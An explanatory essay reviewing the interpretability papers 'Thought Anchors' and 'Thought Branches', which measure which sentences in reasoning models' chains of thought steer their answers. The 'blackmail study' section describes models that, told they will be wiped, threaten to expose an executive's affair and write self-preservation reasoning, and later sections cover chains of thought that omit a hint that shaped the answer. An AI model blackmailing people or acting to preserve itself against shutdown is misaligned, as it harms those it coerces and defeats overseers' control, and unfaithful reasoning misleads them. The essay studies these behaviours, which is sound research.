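# Uzay Macar and "Thought Anchors": what sentence-level analysis implies for interpreting reasoning models

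## What is "Thought Anchors", and why does it study reasoning sentence by sentence?

*Thought Anchors* is a paper by Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, first posted on 23 June 2025. It studies reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. This working, called the chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. To find out which parts matter, the authors propose splitting it into sentences and measuring the influence of each one. They report that a few sentences, which they call thought anchors, have an outsized influence on the later reasoning and the final answer. Most of these sentences set a plan or express doubt about earlier steps.

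The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, although one of its three measurement methods does not examine those parts.

### The authors

Bogdan and Macar did the work as fellows of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Nanda was the main supervisor, and Conmy proposed the resampling method that most of the results depend on.

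Bogdan was then a postdoctoral researcher in psychology and neuroscience at Duke University. Macar's listed affiliation was Aiphabet, a New York non-profit that teaches school pupils about AI. The two contributed equally and flipped a coin for the order of their names, which put Macar second. They flipped again for the follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), written with colleagues, and Macar came first. Macar's latest paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Macar shares first authorship of it with Li Yang, and as of December 2026 it lists Macar's most recent published affiliation.

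### How a reasoning model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To write each token, it makes a forward pass, which turns the text so far into numbers, runs them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has its own pattern of which earlier tokens it weights heavily. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model that Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied, has 48 layers with 40 heads each.

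A forward pass is deterministic, so the same text yields the same probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, before adding it to the text and starting the next pass. A single draw can change the model's answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a physics question put to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model had just written an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. For the first digit of the result, it then gave "9" a probability of 54% (on the way to a wrong answer, 9.8) and "8" a probability of 29%. If the same model is run repeatedly from that point, it will sometimes write "9" and sometimes "8".

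Reasoning models write long chains of thought, called reasoning traces. Bogdan and colleagues picked ten competition-style mathematics problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

The faithfulness of a chain of thought is the degree to which it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is often incomplete, so the working may not fully explain the answer, even though it is in ordinary English. If the prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, for example, a model may choose B more often yet write pages of reasoning without mentioning the professor.

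### Why methods for a single forward pass struggle

Most established techniques in mechanistic interpretability explain a single forward pass, showing how the activations in one layer produce those in the next, up to the choice of the next token. Bogdan and colleagues call this too fine-grained for models that take their own output as input. The average trace in their data took 4,208 passes. Even a perfect account of every pass would leave unexplained how a plan near the beginning led to a calculation eighty sentences later. It would also cover only one of the many traces the model could have written from the same prompt.

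Slides that Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) prepared for *Thought Branches* at the machine-learning conference ICLR list five difficulties: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, non-differentiability, and the lack of an obvious unit of analysis. Serial depth is the number of steps a computation can take one after another. A single pass is limited to the model's 48 layers, but each token the model writes feeds the next pass, so a trace of 4,208 tokens can string together some 200,000 layers. Discreteness and non-differentiability are related. Because an activation is a number, a researcher can raise it slightly and use calculus to work out how the output shifts. This doesn't work for a sampled token, which is either one word or another with nothing in between.

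### The case for the sentence

A reasoning trace has 10 to 30 times as many tokens as sentences, according to Bogdan and Macar, who adapted the paper into a post for LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. (The averages above come to about 29 tokens per sentence.) Analyzing sentences therefore greatly reduces the computation needed for resampling, which means keeping a trace up to a chosen sentence and generating 100 new continuations from there. Doing this at every sentence of an average trace takes about 14,400 continuations, while doing it at every token would take more than 420,000.

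A sentence also tends to put forward a single proposition, which led Bogdan and Macar to suspect that it is a meaningful logical unit. In the paper's examples, one sentence states a plan ("I'll solve this by applying the area formula"), another recalls the formula for the area of a circle, and a third substitutes a radius of 5 and gets 25π. Most of the individual tokens in these sentences, such as "by" and "the", have no identifiable role in the reasoning. A paragraph would combine the plan, the remembered fact and the calculation, so if it turned out to be important, nobody could tell which part made the difference. Bogdan and colleagues make both comparisons, and add that sentences often coincide with the reasoning steps that a language model extracts when asked to divide up a trace.

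These arguments are mostly about what is convenient for the person studying the trace. A sentence could be a convenient size and still not correspond to a unit of the network's computation. I think the agreement with machine-extracted steps is at most weak evidence for using sentences, because a language model learns to divide text from written English, where full stops are the obvious places to divide it.

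### How far the comparison with activations goes

The 2026 slides compare a reasoning model's chain of thought to the activations in a forward pass, with sentences taking the place of intermediate activations. Bogdan and Macar had made a similar comparison in their earlier post, writing that interpretability researchers usually break a computation into intermediate states and study the connections between them, and that in a reasoning trace the sentences are those states.

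The prompt and the text so far determine the probabilities of everything the model might write next, because the model has no other record of its earlier passes. The text therefore carries the computation from one pass to the next, much as activations carry it from layer to layer.

The analogy also suggests experiments that work. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes accordingly. Macar and colleagues did something similar with text. They took chains of thought that a model had written under a misleading hint, pasted the opening sentences after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and it showed that the sentences carried some of the hint's influence.

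But the whole text, including the prompt, carries the state, and a single sentence is only part of it. Later forward passes can draw on the prompt without relying on the text in between. So a hint in the prompt can keep steering a chain of thought that never mentions it, and someone searching for the sentence that represents the hint will not find it.

Editing is also harder. If you delete a sentence, the model may express the same idea later in the trace. The model also often ignores inserted sentences that were handwritten or taken from another model's trace. In the decision-making scenarios that Macar and colleagues tested, such insertions had effects near zero, while sentences resampled from the model itself had much larger effects. A model may also detect edits to its activations as foreign. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers added vectors representing concepts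 such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported one in some of those trials and, under the standard prompt, in none of the trials without an injection.

Swapping a sentence differs most clearly from patching an activation in the role of randomness. The effect of a patch on the next-token probabilities can be measured in one forward pass. Swapping a sentence changes the distribution over whole continuations, so a researcher can't separate the effect of the swap from chance by looking at only one continuation.

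### Tokens as the rival unit

A commenter on the LessWrong post asked how the work differed from *Forking Paths*, which had appeared six months earlier and which the paper cites. The two overlap considerably. Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question. At each token of that answer, they substituted up to ten alternatives that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They call a token where the final answers shifted sharply a forking token. Analyzing each answer used about a million tokens, so they kept to 30 questions for each of seven tasks. Using a statistical model, they found at least one abrupt change in 27% of answers to grade-school math problems, 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and none of the answers to a simple coin-flip task.

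Some of the forks were in places that don't look like reasoning steps. In one mathematics problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether GPT-3.5 wrote an opening parenthesis. This complicates using the sentence as the unit of analysis, because counterfactual importance, the main measure in *Thought Anchors*, counts only replacement sentences whose meaning differs from the original's. If two versions of a sentence differ by a parenthesis but mean the same thing, the measure misses any fork between them.

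In their reply, the *Thought Anchors* team conceded that their resampling was "pretty similar" to the main *Forking Paths* analysis, but named two differences: they had examined sentences, and they had examined reasoning models. They said that on hard multiple-choice questions, a reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B wrote about ten times as many sentences as the base model did when told to think step by step. Reasoning models also backtrack very often, and the team suspected, plausibly, that a model that catches its own mistakes is less affected by a single unlucky token. They also suggested that reasoning models organise their work more into plans and hierarchies, but admitted they had no evidence for this yet. A token-by-token analysis of a reasoning model would test both ideas, but they cited none.

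The paper's better argument for studying sentences is that researchers can label each one as a plan, a recalled fact or a calculation, and then compare the average influence of each type. It is hard to see how to do that with tokens.

"Thought Anchors" measures which sentences later text attends to with a "vertical attention score", the average attention that a sentence receives from the sentences well after it. Another question in the thread was how the authors had learned that vertical attention corresponded to sentences. The reply described this as "an assumption baked into the analysis". The authors had some results in which the scores of individual tokens were more similar within a sentence than between sentences, as one would expect if the assumption were right, but they had nothing more formal to report. The assumption matters because averaging over sentences will produce a score for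 every sentence whether or not the network treats sentences as units.

Other researchers have divided reasoning traces differently. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), a study of why models think for too long, uses "sub-thoughts", segments that must be self-contained, complete and contain an answer. These suit a study of how often a model continues after reaching an answer, but they would not suit *Thought Anchors*, because a sentence that only sets out a plan or expresses doubt contains no answer and would become part of a larger segment.

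Bogdan and Macar claim only that sentences are "a reasonable starting point", and expect that later work may find better ways to divide a trace. A 2026 conference paper, *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, has since provided some support. It trained small classifiers on a model's activations and found that they could predict which sentences were important, so the activations do carry information about sentence-level importance. The same classifiers might do as well on clauses or paragraphs, and only a comparison between units would show whether sentences are special.

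## How does the paper find the sentences that matter, and how strong is the evidence?

Bogdan and Macar's team used three methods. They resampled traces and compared the final answers, looked for sentences that certain attention heads concentrate on, and blocked the model from attending to a sentence to see what changed later. Resampling gives fairly good evidence for the narrow claim that, on hard mathematics problems, planning and doubting sentences shift the final answer more than calculations do. The other two methods agree with resampling only weakly.

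### The traces and the labels

The ten problems come from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked from those it solved only some of the time. This choice is sensible because no sentence can make much difference to the answer on a problem the model always solves, but the results may not carry over to easier problems. In the resulting 20 traces, they analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

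All these figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper, which covers only mathematics. According to its abstract, an October revision also compares question domains and predicts problem difficulty.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the sentences into eight categories:

| Category | Example from the traces |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | "I need to find out how many bits the base-16 number…" |
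| Plan generation | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
| Fact retrieval | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Active computation | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | "Wait, is that always the case?" |
| Result consolidation | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self-checking | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is…" |

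Active computation makes up 32.7% of sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, plan generation 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%.

The paper's main finding depends on these labels, and some are debatable. GPT-4o labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, though it reads as an explanation. The authors trained a simple classifier to recover the labels from the model's activations, and it scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the labels correspond to something in the activations, though perhaps only to surface cues such as the word "Wait".

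### Counterfactual importance

To score a sentence $S_i$, the authors go through four steps:

1. They sample 100 rollouts from the point just before $S_i$. Each begins with a replacement sentence, $T_i$, and runs to a final answer.
2. They sample 100 more from the point just after $S_i$, so that all of these contain the original sentence. (The same rollouts serve as the "before" set for the next sentence.)
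3. They discard replacements that mean much the same as the original. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the authors keep a replacement only if its similarity to the original is below 0.8.
4. They measure how far apart the two sets of final answers are.

In symbols, with $A'$ for the answers after a replacement and $A$ for the answers after the original:

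$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from", and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To calculate it, you multiply each possible answer's probability in the first distribution by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the answer's probability in the second, then add up the results.

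Suppose, as an invented example, that with the original sentence the model answers "12" in 80% of rollouts and "15" in 20%, but when the sentence is replaced, it answers "12" in 30% and "15" in 70%. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the original sentence had raised the share of "12" only from 30% to 35%, the importance would be about 0.006. A shift ten times as large gives a score about a hundred times as large, so a few sentences with large effects can dominate an average. The score also doesn't distinguish sentences that lead the model to the right answer from those that lead it to a wrong one.

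Plan generation and uncertainty management had higher average counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation. The filter in step 3 matters for this comparison. Its threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity in the data, so about half of all replacements pass, but replacements for calculations pass less often. Once the model has written that it will multiply 6 by 65,536, for example, it will usually do so when resampled.

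This leaves some calculations with few usable replacements, and the authors warn that scores based on fewer than about ten are unreliable. That probably doesn't explain the main result, because small samples tend to inflate KL divergence, which would raise the scores for calculations.

A more serious concern is that the filter may miss wrong numbers. An embedding model is likely to rate "So, 6×65536=393216" and the same sentence with one wrong digit as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the arithmetic slip as a rewording, even if it made the answer wrong. This would bias the measure against calculations, and the paper does not test for it.

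The authors also admit that they don't fully handle overdetermination, where several earlier sentences would each have been enough to produce a later one. Replacing any one of them changes little, so all of them look unimportant. They don't formally examine error correction either. If the model usually corrects a bad replacement, the original sentence scores low even though the model had to do extra work without it. Macar and colleagues later added a measure called resilience for the related problem of content that reappears after its removal.

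### Why forcing an early answer gives a different ranking

Earlier studies often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues tried this too, appending "Therefore, the final answer is" after each sentence and collecting 100 answers. Active computation sentences had the greatest effect by this measure.

The two rankings differ because they measure different things. When a calculation produces the number the problem asks for, a model forced to answer can report it. A plan to do that calculation contains no number, so the forced answers barely change. With resampling, the model can carry out the plan, so the plan's score includes its effect on later steps. The calculation scores lower because the model would probably have done it anyway.

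So the finding that planning matters more than calculation depends on what "matters" means. Forced answers are better for learning when the model has enough information to answer, while resampling is clearly better for finding where a trace could have gone another way.

### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show whether one sentence makes a particular later sentence more likely. The score is a difference between two probabilities:

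$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S^{\text{Fut.}}) = P(S^{\text{Fut.}} \text{ occurs} \mid S_i) - P(S^{\text{Fut.}} \text{ occurs} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

A later sentence counts as occurring if some sentence in the rollout has a similarity to it of at least 0.8. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the filter on $T_i$. If the authors' code does the same, some "replacements" repeat the original and the scores are too small.)

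In one incorrect trace, the model tries to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in a book's page numbers, which run from 1 to 488. A sentence stating a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A later sentence, in which the model added up its counts of the digit 4 and got 187, lowered the probability of a subsequent recheck of the 4s by 0.22.

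The total is wrong because the model counted 48 fours in the units place. There are 49, which makes the correct total 188. The model rechecked the hundreds place instead, where its count was right. The sentence proposing that check raised the probability of the final answer by 0.41, so the model's doubt was influential, as the paper's theory predicts.

### Receiver heads

The second method uses the model's attention patterns. For each attention head, the authors compute every sentence's vertical attention score, which measures how much attention it receives from sentences at least four later. Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. The authors measure this concentration with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

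These heads are fairly consistent. Kurtosis scores from half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with scores from the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. The average for randomly selected heads was 0.45, so much of the agreement is common to attention heads in general.

Receiver heads attended most to plan generation, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences, and little to active computation. But attention doesn't establish influence, so the authors also switched off receiver heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems, running the model 16 times on each. As a control, they switched off equal numbers of other heads in the same layers.

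| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Accuracy with all heads working was 64.1%. Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference, and at 256 there was no clear gap between removing receiver heads and removing control heads. At 512, removing control heads lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and removing receiver heads instead lowered it by about 10 more, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.02). Most of the drop therefore comes from losing over a quarter of the model's heads, whichever they are.

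This is weak evidence that receiver heads have a special role in reasoning. The main comparison of sentence categories uses the top 16 heads, but the experiment found a difference only after removing 32 times as many. The authors suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing heads. That may be true, but it would also make it hard to show that any small group of heads matters.

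A sentence's position in the trace can also bias its score. A late sentence shares attention with many earlier ones, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises the score. The authors see no reason why these effects should cancel out. They say they found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidates their findings, but their only correction is to ignore pairs of sentences that are close together.

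### Attention suppression

For the third method, the authors keep the text of the trace fixed and block all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They then compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block, again using KL divergence. To measure the effect on a later sentence, they average the logarithms of the KL divergences over its tokens.

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including any effect through the intermediate text it causes the model to write. Suppression is meant to isolate the direct effect by keeping that text the same. It does this imperfectly, because blocking attention to the sentence also changes the activations at the intermediate tokens, and later tokens can still attend to those.

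The authors worry that a trace with a hidden sentence is unlike anything in the model's training data. A large change in the model's probabilities might therefore reflect the strangeness of the input more than the sentence's role in the argument. They also assume that next-token probabilities capture what a sentence means. For both reasons, they say suppression needs checking against resampling.

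### A worked example: 66666 in base 16

The paper applies all three methods to a trace about how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model multiplied five digits by four and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its initial zero doesn't count.

In sentence 12, the model wrote that it should check the result by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 proposed a specific method: calculate the value in decimal, then find how many bits that value needs. The model went on to compute

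$$6\times16^4 + 6\times16^3 + 6\times16^2 + 6\times16 + 6 = 419{,}430.$$

The number lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it has 19 bits. The model pointed out the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the arithmetic, and suggested in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

When the authors resampled the trace, accuracy fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answers did not reveal its importance. Three of the five alternatives that the paper lists for sentence 13 led to a wrong answer, even though they followed sentence 12, which mentions the leading zero, the reason 20 is wrong. One of those three wrote the first digit as 0110. A human reader might well have picked sentence 12 as the most important because it mentions that zero. Of the two alternatives that succeeded,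 one proposed converting to decimal, as the original did, so the plan seems to matter here, rather than its exact wording.

Bogdan and Macar go further in their post, writing that sentence 13 determines the contents of all the later sentences. That claim is too strong, because a differently worded alternative, to convert the number "step by step", also led to the right answer.

The examples given for the other two methods do not include sentence 13. Bogdan and Macar list sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 as examples that receive high attention from receiver heads. Most of these begin a calculation, start a check or note the conflict between the answers 19 and 20, so they divide the trace into sensible chunks. The links that the paper highlights from attention suppression run from sentence 12 to 43 and 66, from 43 to 65, and from 32 to 46 and 59. Both lists include sentences 46 and 59, and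 sentences 42 and 64 in the first list are next to 43 and 65 in the second.

The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 is the most appealing because it connects an early doubt to its resolution more than fifty sentences later. But both sentences mention leading zeros, so blocking sentence 12 could make sentence 66 less predictable simply because the model can no longer attend to the phrase it is about to repeat.

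### How well the methods agree

Across all 20 traces, the paper reports these average rank correlations, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship:

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |

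Receiver-head attention correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 traces, and suppression did in 19. But the correlations are small. With a correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, considering that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy.

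Noise does lower correlations. The authors could have estimated how much by splitting each sentence's 100 rollouts in half and checking how well the two sets of scores agreed. They did a similar test for receiver heads but report none for resampling. Without it, readers can't tell whether 0.2 is close to the highest correlation possible with data this noisy.

Distance may explain some of the agreement. A sentence usually has more effect on its neighbours than on distant sentences, so two methods could correlate just because both detect closeness. Suppression and resampling correlated more strongly, at 0.34, for sentences fewer than five apart. The authors suggest this is because nearby effects are more often direct. But *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace relate as discourse, found that suppression scores predicted those relations no better than choosing the nearest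 steps.

All three correlations also concern effects on later sentences. None compares attention or suppression with counterfactual importance for the final answer, the measure behind the claim that a few sentences steer the result. The only evidence linking them to that measure is a partial match across sentence categories. Planning and uncertainty sentences score above calculation on both receiver-head attention and counterfactual importance, but self-checking sentences get a lot of attention and have low counterfactual importance. Perhaps most checks confirm what the model has already worked out, so later text refers to them but they rarely change the answer. They also tend to come in the second half of a trace, where position could distort their attention scores.

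Receiver-head scores take much less compute than resampling, and the authors give this as a reason to use them. With a correlation of 0.22, the scores might help choose which sentences to resample first, but they can't replace resampling for judging an individual sentence.

### What held up on a second model

The authors repeated the resampling on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller reasoning model, with the same ten problems and 100 rollouts per sentence. Planning and uncertainty sentences again had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and calculation sentences. This is the best evidence that the main result isn't specific to one model.

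The receiver-head findings partly replicated in the Llama model. Some of its heads also concentrated attention on a few sentences, and planning, uncertainty and self-checking again received more attention than facts and calculations. The authors used the top 64 heads for this comparison instead of 16 because the differences were more pronounced with 64. Receiver heads were more common in later layers in the Qwen model, but not in the Llama model.

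Comparing the reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions also gave mixed results. In the Qwen reasoning model, the most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads as in its base model. The Llama model showed no difference, so the authors call their suggestion that reasoning models narrow their attention "somewhat tenuous". They did not repeat the suppression analysis on Llama.

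Both models learned to reason from the outputs of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and may have picked up its tendency to write out plans and say "Wait". Repeating the analysis on a model trained on a different model's outputs would be a stronger test.

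## What do the authors say follows, and did their later work bear it out?

In their forum post, Bogdan and Macar described implications for debugging, mechanistic interpretability and the study of faithfulness. Their follow-up, *Thought Branches*, gave the most support to the claim about faithfulness. It also showed that their measure of importance can fail outside mathematics, which weakens the case for using it in debugging, and it did little to extend the mechanistic work.

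### The three implications

Researchers who study faithfulness usually ask why a model left out something that influenced its answer. Bogdan and Macar suspected it would be more informative to ask why a model writes anything in its chain of thought. If most sentences are there because they help produce the answer, a model may omit information simply because mentioning it wouldn't help.

They recommended starting debugging with the sentences that have the highest counterfactual importance, because someone reading a trace will often miss them. Their example was the base-16 trace, where the most important sentence merely proposes another way to do the calculation. They also hoped that resampling scores could serve as the ground truth for developing methods that need less compute and might be fast enough to monitor models at scale.

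The third implication was for mechanistic interpretability, which had rarely considered computations that depend on interactions between many tokens. Bogdan and Macar expected written reasoning to be valuable in future models, so they saw their work as a productive extension of the field. They left several questions open, including whether developers could train models to mark the most important steps in their own reasoning.

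### The visualization tool

The authors released an open-source tool, thought-anchors.com, that draws a reasoning trace as a directed acyclic graph, with links running only from earlier sentences to later ones. Each sentence is a node, and more important sentences have larger nodes. Dashed grey lines show causal effects between sentences. Hovering over a node shows the sentence's properties and lets the user compare alternative rollouts.

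In the base-16 problem, which the tool lists as "Hex to Binary", a user can look for the turning point by node size and then read what the model wrote there in other rollouts. These alternatives are probably the most useful part because they show what else the model might have done, while a large node only indicates that the answers shifted.

Bogdan and colleagues call the interface a proof of concept. In their 2026 slides, Macar and colleagues list its uses as interpretability and offline debugging. Neither *Thought Anchors* nor *Thought Branches* tests whether people find errors faster with the graph than by reading the trace. The graph also relies on the original resampling scores. If the model tends to repeat an idea after it is removed, the sentence that first states it may get a small node even though the idea matters.

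### Why a model mentions anything at all

The team returned to the faithfulness question in July 2025 with a post by Bogdan, Macar, Conmy and Nanda, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*. They describe four things that sentences in a chain of thought can do:

- record an intermediate result that the model couldn't reliably produce in one forward pass
- retrieve a fact, which may be stored only in the model's late layers but becomes available to every layer once it is in the text
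- draw attention back to an important part of a long prompt
- evaluate and correct earlier steps

Mentioning a hint usually does none of these. The models in such experiments often answer in under 500 tokens, so they are unlikely to lose track of a hint in the prompt. The authors did see models mention hints when reconsidering an answer ("Wait, the professor suggested answer B"), where the hint gives a reason to change the answer. This account explains many omissions without assuming a motive to deceive.

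A commenter on *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* objected that some of the text in a chain of thought may have no function, since Tamera Lanham and colleagues had found in 2023 that cutting it short often leaves the answer unchanged. One of the authors replied that checking a hunch is still useful if it changes the answer on perhaps 1–10% of similar problems, but conceded that when a reasoning model writes at length about 2 + 2, the text is probably an artefact of training. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a sentence that changed nothing in one trace can still count as useful for its effect on other problems.

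### The blackmail study

*Thought Branches*, which appeared in October 2025 and then at ICLR 2026, starts with a case where a model states a reason for its actions. Macar and Bogdan led the work, with Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan. They adapted a scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional consulting firm. It reads emails revealing that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm, seven minutes after the session begins, and that the executive in charge of the wipe, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning can include sentences that look like a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival".

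Macar and colleagues tested two Qwen models, a Llama model adapted by Nvidia, and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

The original counterfactual importance measure had separated planning from calculation in mathematics, but in the blackmail case it gave fairly uniform scores across all types of sentence, so it couldn't show which kinds led to blackmail. The authors attribute this to the models' tendency to restate an idea after a researcher removes it, which makes the original sentence look unimportant.

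Rajamanoharan proposed a way around this, which the authors call resilience:

1. Resample from the chosen sentence, and look through the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning.
2. If the match is close enough, move to the matching sentence and resample from there.
3. Repeat until no close match remains. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience score.

The authors then calculated a stricter version of importance, "counterfactual++", using only rollouts in which the idea never returned:

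$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The notation is the same as for the original measure, but every sentence $T_j$ from position $i$ onwards must now differ in meaning from $S_i$.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. On the stricter measure of importance, they scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would shift a yes-or-no decision near 50% by two to four percentage points. Planning sentences scored higher. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

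The higher score for planning is weak evidence that the decision came from planning, because a trace that ends in blackmail will nearly always contain a plan to blackmail someone. Keeping only the rollouts that never mention such a plan therefore selects rollouts that end some other way, and the score would be high even if the decision had come from elsewhere. The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this problem. It is also a little more convincing because the labelling instructions put any plan that emphasised survival in the self-preservation category, which scored low even though it could include some plans.

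But the threat of being wiped stays in the prompt when Macar and colleagues remove a sentence from the reasoning. The experiment shows that *stating* a survival goal has little effect. It can't rule out that the model responds to the threat without stating the goal. In their results section, they suggest that the statements are after-the-fact rationalizations. The interpretation in their discussion is more cautious and more reliable. There, they call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models, since the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the network.

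### Changing a model's reasoning

Bogdan and Macar had also hoped that thought anchors would allow more targeted steering of a model. *Thought Branches* tests how best to steer by comparing on-policy edits, which the model could plausibly have written at that point, with off-policy edits, which it would not have written.

The authors inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. For on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. Only the on-policy edits changed the final outcome much, and in some cases they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar when the authors inserted sentences at random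 positions instead of the five most important in each trace.

They also graded what happened immediately after each insertion:

| Scenario | No effect, handwritten | No effect, resampled | Plan changed, handwritten | Plan changed, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

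In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but hardly changed the final outcome. This suggests the model often takes up the new idea briefly, then returns to its earlier plan. In mathematics, handwritten sentences were more likely to have an immediate effect, although resampled ones averaged slightly higher on a separate scale of effect size. The authors suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Their case against handwritten edits is therefore strongest for decision-making, and they limit it to decision-making in the paper's abstract.

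It's also unclear why the handwritten sentences fail. The 2026 slides suggest that the model may treat the inserted text as either "not me" or "not relevant". A sampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, while a stock sentence such as "But I'm not sure" could go anywhere. Testing handwritten sentences tailored to each trace would help separate the two explanations.

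### Hints and nudged reasoning

The last part of *Thought Branches* returns to information that the model doesn't mention. It includes the experiment in which the authors took reasoning written with a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and pasted it after the same question without the hint. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 40 multiple-choice problems where the hint raised the rate of a wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each problem, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

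The rate of hinted answers usually climbed without a sudden jump at any one sentence, so Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step, the hint slightly shifts which fact the model recalls, how it frames that fact and whether it backtracks. The July 2025 post gives a hypothetical example in which a sentence supporting the hinted answer has a 10% chance of appearing instead of 5%. Many such shifts could add up to a different answer.

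They contrast nudging with post-hoc rationalization, in which a model reaches an answer first and then generates a justification for it. One argument for nudging is that hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time. If the model simply adopted the professor's answer, it would presumably give that answer more often.

An outside replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* (2026), helps to show how much the pasting experiment can establish. Its author pasted the same traces into two smaller models. With the whole trace in place, the rate of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in one model and from 31% to 77% in the other. But traces that the original model had written without a hint, and that reached the correct answer, pulled the smaller models towards the correct answer about as strongly. (The replication also found only 38 distinct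 questions in the released results, because some appeared more than once.)

A model tends to follow whatever reasoning it is given. Macar and colleagues selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and any trace will probably favour its final answer more and more as it goes on. A better control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those produced the same gradual curve, we could learn little about hints from it.

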